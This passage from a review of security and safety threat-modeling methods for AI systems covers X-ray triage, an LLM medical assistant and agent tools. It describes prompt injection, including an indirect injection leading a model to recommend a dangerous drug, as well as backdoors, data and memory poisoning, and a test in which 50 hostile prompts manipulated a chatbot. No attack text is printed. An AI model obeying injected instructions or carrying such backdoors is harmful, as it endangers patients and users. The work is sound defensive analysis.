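Baltruschat and colleagues simulated this rule, moving an X-ray to the front of the queue once it had waited for the maximum time. The longest wait for a collapsed lung fell from 1,178 minutes to 979, while the average rose only from 35.6 minutes to 38.5. The rule doesn't depend on why the classifier gave a low rating, so it would also help against flipped labels, an old model, a perturbed X-ray and a backdoor, even if the designer had never heard of them.

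Another result from the simulation supports Young and Leveson even more strongly. Baltruschat and colleagues adjusted the classifier to miss only 5% of collapsed lungs, down from 18%. The longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes, probably because the missed cases now waited behind many more false alarms. A team focused on protecting the classifier's accuracy could easily have made the same adjustment and thought it had reduced the worst delays.

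Starting with losses also helps an analyst find causes that aren't attacks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to a clinical early warning system and traces many missed or delayed detections to poor feedback between the system and the doctor. For example, doctors may start to ignore alerts or switch them off. A radiologist might do the same after too many false alerts, but neither STRIDE nor the eleven attacks would lead an analyst to ask about it.

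Analysts may find fewer threats if they leave looking for them until late. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, analysed a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship. After using STPA-Sec, they tried adding five other techniques to see what each would contribute. A data flow diagram revealed five more security threats, mostly missing encryption between components, which was more than any other added technique revealed. They then reversed the order, doing the security analysis before looking for unsafe actions. Their new diagram included links such as the ship's 4G connection, which they could have overlooked because it wasn't directly part of the controls. They identified more connections whose compromise could make the ship act unsafely, and concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks.

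This evidence is useful, but it comes from one boat. Torkildson and colleagues were also analysing the boat for the second time, so they may have found more partly because they knew it better. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations from using STPA-Sec on a hybrid vehicle's battery system, so the boat isn't the only difficult case.

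A more recent exercise suggests that defenders miss attacks more than hazards. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) had one team use STPA-Sec to defend a system with AI components while another planned attacks on it. The teams identified the same four losses and most of the same hazards, although the defenders missed one. But the defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attackers' 21 ideas. Attacks depend on how engineers build a system, but Walsh and colleagues point out that hazards don't, which would explain why the teams mostly agreed on hazards. Only ten of the 21 attacks worked even partly, so not every unanticipated attack succeeded.

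An analyst who starts with losses in the X-ray system quickly reaches "urgent case placed low" and the maximum wait. But the natural diagram for that analysis shows what controls the queue, and the training set and model registry don't control it from day to day. Unless the analyst adds them, flipped labels and restored models could be left off the list, as the 4G link was.

The maximum wait limits the harm from low ratings of urgent cases but does not prevent it. Even with the rule, the longest wait for a collapsed lung was 979 minutes (over 16 hours), still longer than when radiologists worked in order of arrival. Some collapsed lungs need immediate treatment, so the hospital also has to make these low ratings rarer, and it needs to know their causes to do that. The correction flow in particular needs protection.

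The rule can also fail under attack. It depends on the worklist service's record of when each X-ray arrived, so an attacker who could keep resetting the arrival time would stop a case from ever reaching the limit. A flood of false emergencies could leave so many X-rays over the limit at once that moving them all to the front would achieve little. And if someone had removed the signs of disease from the image, as Mirsky and colleagues did, the radiologist would open it on time and see what looked like a healthy patient. Only the last threat is independent of the rule. An analyst could find the other two by adding the rule to the diagram, with its clock as a new data store, and asking the STRIDE questions again.

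Young and Leveson's order does save some work, because an analyst who writes down the physical losses first can set aside membership inference and most of the 20 questions about information disclosure. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the original method for giving too little attention to matters other than safety. That is a fair complaint for the hospital as a whole, which must also protect its patients' privacy, but the narrow focus mostly helps an analyst who is trying to keep a patient with a collapsed lung from waiting until morning.

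## How practitioners combine the two

Most published ways of combining the two methods start from a diagram and take the attacks from a catalogue. They differ in who matches the attacks to the parts of the system and in how analysts shorten the resulting list. Nobody seems to have compared any of the combinations described here with either method alone, so the published cases mostly show that the two can be combined in practice.

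### Diagram first, then the catalogue

The best-documented case is an assistant that answers medical questions from patients and doctors. The user types a question into a web application. An orchestrator, the software that plans the work, fetches the patient's records and perhaps a translation or an entry from a clinical knowledge base. It passes all this to a language model, which writes the answer.

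*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) models the system as five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. STRIDE-per-element gives 167 questions for this diagram, counting repudiation for data stores as the paper does. The language model could be drawn as a process, with six questions, or as a data store, with four. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose a process because the model would run on the organisation's own servers. They would have drawn a model rented over the internet as an external entity and asked mainly about spoofing and repudiation. A company that rents its model could therefore end up asking only those two questions about the component that writes the medical advice.

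Before going through the elements, Nagaraja and Bahsi prepared a list of attacks, starting from ATLAS and comparing it with OWASP's top ten for language model applications. Seven of the ten OWASP entries had a counterpart in ATLAS. They added two of the other three, excessive agency and insecure output handling (other software using the model's output without checking it). They report that most of the threats they found came from this list. They had drawn the diagram before making the list, but used it mainly to show where the listed attacks could happen.

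It was still useful to find prompt injection both on the flow from the user to the web application and at the model itself, because the two places allow different defences. Security staff can filter the input on the flow, and data scientists can train the model to resist bad instructions. An analyst who had ticked "prompt injection" once in a catalogue might have stopped at one defence.

The third unmatched OWASP entry was overreliance, which they left out because they assumed the model's outputs were trustworthy. They also left training data poisoning to the supplier's contract. A hazard analyst could not assume the outputs are trustworthy, because a doctor believing a wrong answer is often the last step before a patient gets hurt.

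Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, then built attack trees from these threats. Each tree starts from an attacker's goal, which is to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or disrupt access. They split each threat into a precondition, the attack and the final impact, which makes it already close to an entry in a hazard log. For an indirect prompt injection, the precondition is that the system uses an outside source without cleaning its text. The attack is an instruction hidden in that source, and the impact is that the model recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient.

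The published detailed results cover only interference with medical procedures. They list four risks, each scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted advice on medication | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Procedures that nobody authorised | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

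This second analysis also allows for an organisation that retrains its model, which makes poisoning possible again. The attacker needs access to the training data, a model that the organisation retrains, and weak checks on the data, all at the same time. Dropping one assumption restored a branch of the tree, which is a good reason to write assumptions down.

Nagaraja and Bahsi had no reference list of threats to test against and left validation by healthcare and security practitioners to future work. The scores are their own judgement. They rate the last risk as moderate because staff can often reverse the error, but a doctor might disagree if the misplaced data were another patient's allergies.

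A follow-up, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), adds defences to the trees and concludes that many attacks pass through a few shared points, such as the orchestrator and the login. A defence at one of these points might also stop attacks that nobody listed, although the conclusion depends on trees that Nagaraja and Bahsi drew themselves. *ISADM* follows a similar order for financial systems. Microsoft's tool generates STRIDE threats from the diagram, and analysts then match ATT&CK techniques to them.

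### A catalogue stored by asset

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, software that looks up the threats for each asset in a diagram. The user draws the system from a set of 72 symbols, then decides which of the threats apply. The team made the symbols for the AI assets in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They also converted ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and ENISA's own catalogue into a form that links each threat to a category of asset and a stage of the life cycle. They tell users to draw the collection of training data even if another company did it, which would have filled the gap in the glucose diagram.

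ThreatFinderAI was tested on a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts in security and data science first analysed the platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people, including a pharmacist and a lawyer, then analysed it with the tool. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. One of the four was the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the assets.

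This result is encouraging but limited, because participants only had to recognise the experts' 44 threats, all of which were in the tool's stored list of 96. Accepting the whole list would have given a recall of 100% and, if the other 52 threats didn't apply, a precision of 46%. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept. The experts had compiled their threats from industry reports and research papers, so both lists could lack a threat specific to this platform. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues later applied ThreatFinderAI to the market-report system, it missed five of the nine OWASP categories.

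Von der Assen and colleagues also describe a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. An architect drew the proposed system, and the tool found ten assets. The firm cared most about the confidentiality of customer data, and filtering for confidentiality left four assets. The tool suggested six threats to the customer data. Three concerned the model's development, which didn't use that data, so the architect dropped them. The firm already knew about a fourth, theft from its existing database. The remaining two were customer data leaking through the prompt and sensitive data appearing in the output.

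The filters saved a lot of reading, but the first one relied on a safeguard. The firm gave the integrity of the letters a low priority because an advisor would check each one. In a medical system, the same reasoning would drop every threat of a wrong dose from the analysis because a nurse is supposed to notice the error.

### New meanings for STRIDE

Other designers add AI attacks to STRIDE itself. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, and attempts to corrupt an agent's memory or reasoning. Several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, read a picture of the system and list threats. A separate language model then reconciles their lists.

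Bandara and colleagues trained the vision-language models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with labelled threats, and set aside a sixth of them for testing. They show how the models' errors fell during training, with some signs of memorisation, and compare answers before and after, but they don't report precision or recall. On one diagram, a model found only prompt injection before training, and also found a poisoned memory and an unsafe tool afterwards. Even a high score on the synthetic diagrams would mainly show that the models had learned the labels. The new category could still be useful without the software, because people can add it to the STRIDE table by hand as a seventh column.

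The 2026 framework *STRIDE-AI*, which is separate from Mauri and Damiani's method, keeps six categories but gives them new meanings. This is riskier because an analyst who used only the new meanings on the glucose system could miss the threats in the last column.

| Category | Meaning in the 2026 framework | Threat the old meaning covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Imitating a trusted model | A rogue meter sends invented readings |
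| Tampering | Poisoning the data or the model | Someone alters a reading on the Bluetooth link |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | A clinician denies having entered a dose |
| Information disclosure | Reconstructing training data from the model | A stranger reads the patient's history on the phone |
| Denial of service | Exhausting the model's computing resources | Someone blocks a dose on its way to the app |
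| Elevation of privilege | Getting past the model's safety training | Another app on the phone takes control of the pump |

The analyst maps the data flows, applies these categories at each trust boundary, draws attack trees and picks defences by risk score. The test used a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. Its designers sent it 50 hostile prompts, three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they cleaned the incoming text and marked it as separate from the instructions, 15% succeeded. This is good evidence that the defences worked on that chatbot, but little evidence of how many threats the method finds, because all 50 prompts tried to manipulate the chatbot through its input and the test had no list of other threats that the analysts should have found.

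### Ninety-six threats to a husky detector

In 2020 a security blogger built Husky AI, a web service that decides whether a photo shows a husky, and then looked for ways to attack it. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* reports that Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool produced 96 threats from a diagram of the service, many of them repetitive. *ThreatForest* (2026) explains that such tools produce repetitive threats because they attach stock threats to each type of element and each crossing of a trust boundary, so a diagram with ten similar flows produces ten similar sets of threats.

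The blogger considered the tool's list useful for catching things people forget, but didn't rely on it. The blogger used STRIDE to brainstorm threats to six groups of assets, including the training images, the stored model and the public interface, and published 19 threats with notes on the defences. Nine machine learning threats were selected for actual attacks, including altered photos, a backdoored model file and tampering with the training images.

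One published threat was that users might poison the model by uploading photos with false labels, which didn't apply because Husky AI didn't learn from users. The blogger recorded it anyway "for completeness", and anyone who later made the service learn from its users would find the warning. The 96 generated threats have no such record, so a reader can't tell why most of them disappeared.

In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024), twelve medical device security experts described similar habits. Two of them mentioned exporting the Microsoft tool's threats to a spreadsheet and reviewing them by hand. The quality of this pruning depends on the reviewer, and it can't add threats that the tool never generated, such as the flaws in the mock bank's AI customer support.

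### Which to read first

A catalogue could give analysts ideas they would never have had, or it could limit their thinking to what it contains. Practitioners use catalogues at different stages. Siva Kumar and colleagues had engineers start with the list, and Nagaraja and Bahsi prepared theirs before examining the elements, while the ISADM analysts matched attacks afterwards.

There is little evidence on which order is better. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, describes testing a language model after researchers reported removing its knowledge of Harry Potter. He hadn't read their full paper and thinks this helped, because otherwise he might have accepted that the model had forgotten words such as "muggle" and probably wouldn't have tried the same experiments. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns testing, not listing threats. Shostack calls avoiding such anchoring "an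 under-studied topic".

The experts that Thompson and colleagues interviewed didn't follow a fixed order. Each analysed two fictional devices, such as an insulin pump or a surgical robot. In 11 of the 24 analyses they mixed several approaches, and in six they followed a particular use of the device from start to finish. Some began with a defence and only then considered what it was for. Thompson and colleagues didn't measure how many threats the experts missed, so these habits aren't necessarily good ones.

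Examining the diagram before reading the catalogue is probably safer, because an analyst can't forget the catalogue once they have read it. The first pass may be weak on attacks such as backdoors, but reading the catalogue afterwards can fill that gap. Better still, two people can work separately and compare lists at the end.

### Cutting 264 questions

The X-ray system has 24 elements. Pairing each element with each of Microsoft's eleven attacks gives 264 pairs to check, which would take one analyst 22 hours at five minutes each. Most of the pairs make no sense, so the analyst has to remove them without removing a real threat.

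The quickest way to reduce the work is to examine only the data flows that cross trust boundaries. Nagaraja and Bahsi divided their system into eight zones, treated all data crossing between zones as suspect, and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. Suppose the hospital's analysts treated everything on its own network as one zone, including the scanner and the radiologists' screens. Only two of the 13 flows would cross the boundary, those from the partner hospital and the model supplier. The analysts would then miss the flipped labels, the restored old model and the swapped X-ray, the three threats that only the diagram revealed.

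They could draw smaller zones around the images, the classifier, the worklist service, training and the model registry. Then 11 of the 13 flows would cross a boundary, so the rule would let them skip only two. Nagaraja and Bahsi's own attack tree includes poisoning of the orchestrator's memory, which is inside one of their zones. Boundaries can help analysts decide what to examine first, but they don't justify skipping the rest.

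Cutting attacks by their preconditions is safer because someone can check whether the preconditions hold. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) sort threats to language model systems by design choices, such as whether the model keeps learning and where its prompts come from. The same approach rules out reprogramming and the malicious provider for the X-ray system, because neither has a way in, and leaves 216 questions. Model inversion, membership inference and model stealing don't change a rating by themselves, so they come off the list too. The first two go to the privacy staff, and stealing becomes a note under perturbation, since a stolen copy helps an attacker prepare images. That leaves six attacks and 144 questions.

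The last cut removes places where an attack couldn't happen.

| Attack | Where it could happen | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Anywhere an X-ray passes before it reaches the classifier | 8 |
| Poisoning | Anywhere an X-ray or a correction passes on its way into training | 15 |
| Physical-world examples | The scanner and the partner hospital | 2 |
| Supply chain | The supplier and the flow that brings its model | 2 |
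| Backdoor | Anywhere someone makes, stores, sends or runs the model | 7 |
| Software dependencies | The four processes and three data stores | 7 |

The total is 41, or about three and a half hours' work. Even this careful cut can miss an attack, because the row for poisoning leaves out the flow that carries X-rays to the radiologist's screen. An attacker who altered an image there could lead the radiologist to make an honest but mistaken correction, which would then enter the training set. STRIDE's question about tampering with that flow might catch this, so the analysts also need the open STRIDE questions, about 60 of them if information disclosure is left out. Together the two sets take a little over eight hours.

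An existing defence is a much worse reason to skip a threat. In the risk-first method that Tuma and colleagues tested, analysts skip threats to any element they assume a security mechanism already protects. At the solar plant, analysts who assumed the data was safe because the loggers sign it would have missed the flipped labels. Analysts should keep the threat in the analysis and ask what the defence covers.

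Analysts should take the remaining questions in order of severity. STRIDE doesn't rank threats, and *TRACE* notes that STRIDE's companion scoring scheme, DREAD, fell out of use because its scores were subjective. *SecMLOps* (2026), in a STRIDE analysis of a pedestrian detection system, gives a threat at most a medium rating if it causes neither direct physical harm nor serious financial loss. A hazard analyst would separate physical harm from financial loss.

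The number of people at risk also matters, but even experts often leave it out. Thompson and colleagues found that only two of seven analyses of the insulin pump explicitly included harm to several patients at once. In the X-ray system, poisoning, the supply chain and backdoors can affect every patient with a similar condition, so the 24 questions about them should come first.

### When to stop

Embrace The Red suggests finding at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset. The rule is easy to check, and it exposes gaps. Six groups of assets and six STRIDE categories give 36 combinations, and the 19 published threats cover 24 of them. None of those threats involves denial of service against the public interface, even though anyone on the internet can reach it. But the rule sets only a minimum, so a team that had found injected data at the solar plant could have ticked "tampering"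 and stopped before finding the flipped labels.

In interviews by Thompson and colleagues, none of the 12 experts checked the finished threat model for gaps. They did consider which risks to transfer to others, such as the hospital, and which defences mattered most for safety. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which left little time for a final check, so the experts may be more thorough at work.

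A more demanding rule is to stop when every remaining question has a written answer and a second person, looking only at the diagram and the hazards, can't add a threat that leads to one of those hazards. No experiment has tested this rule, but later readers can at least see from the written answers what the team considered. The team can also reopen particular answers when it adds a data source, changes a supplier or gets a new release of the catalogue.

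### A procedure for a small team

Three or four people are enough for the analysis. In the *SecMLOps* analysis, a security engineer ran the session, an architect mapped the data flows and a data scientist supplied the model's weaknesses. A hazard analysis also needs someone who can judge the injuries, such as a doctor. Half of the experts that Thompson and colleagues interviewed wanted closer links between security and safety work but knew of no suitable method. Practitioners therefore rely mostly on judgement to connect the two.

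| Step | What the team does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the losses and hazards, and rates the assets by how they could contribute | Some evidence: Tuma and colleagues' risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, but there were only four teams |
| 2 | Draws the system, including training, suppliers and whoever acts on the output | Some evidence: three published methods missed threats to parts that the market-report diagram didn't show |
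| 3 | Asks the STRIDE questions about each element, without looking at a catalogue | Evidence from 27 student teams for elements over interactions; judgement for leaving the catalogue until later |
| 4 | Has someone else go through a catalogue and mark each entry "applies", "does not apply" or "unknown", with a reason | Weak evidence that catalogues help professionals; judgement for the separate lists and the three verdicts |
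| 5 | Merges the lists, pairs the remaining attacks with places, and cuts pairs only where a precondition fails | Judgement |
| 6 | Writes the place, mechanism, precondition and effect of each threat, and traces it to a hazard | Judgement: Nagaraja and Bahsi did something similar but have not validated it |
| 7 | Orders the threats by severity of injury and number of people at risk, then chooses safeguards | Judgement |
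| 8 | Gives the diagram and hazards to a fresh reader, and records what would reopen each answer | Judgement |
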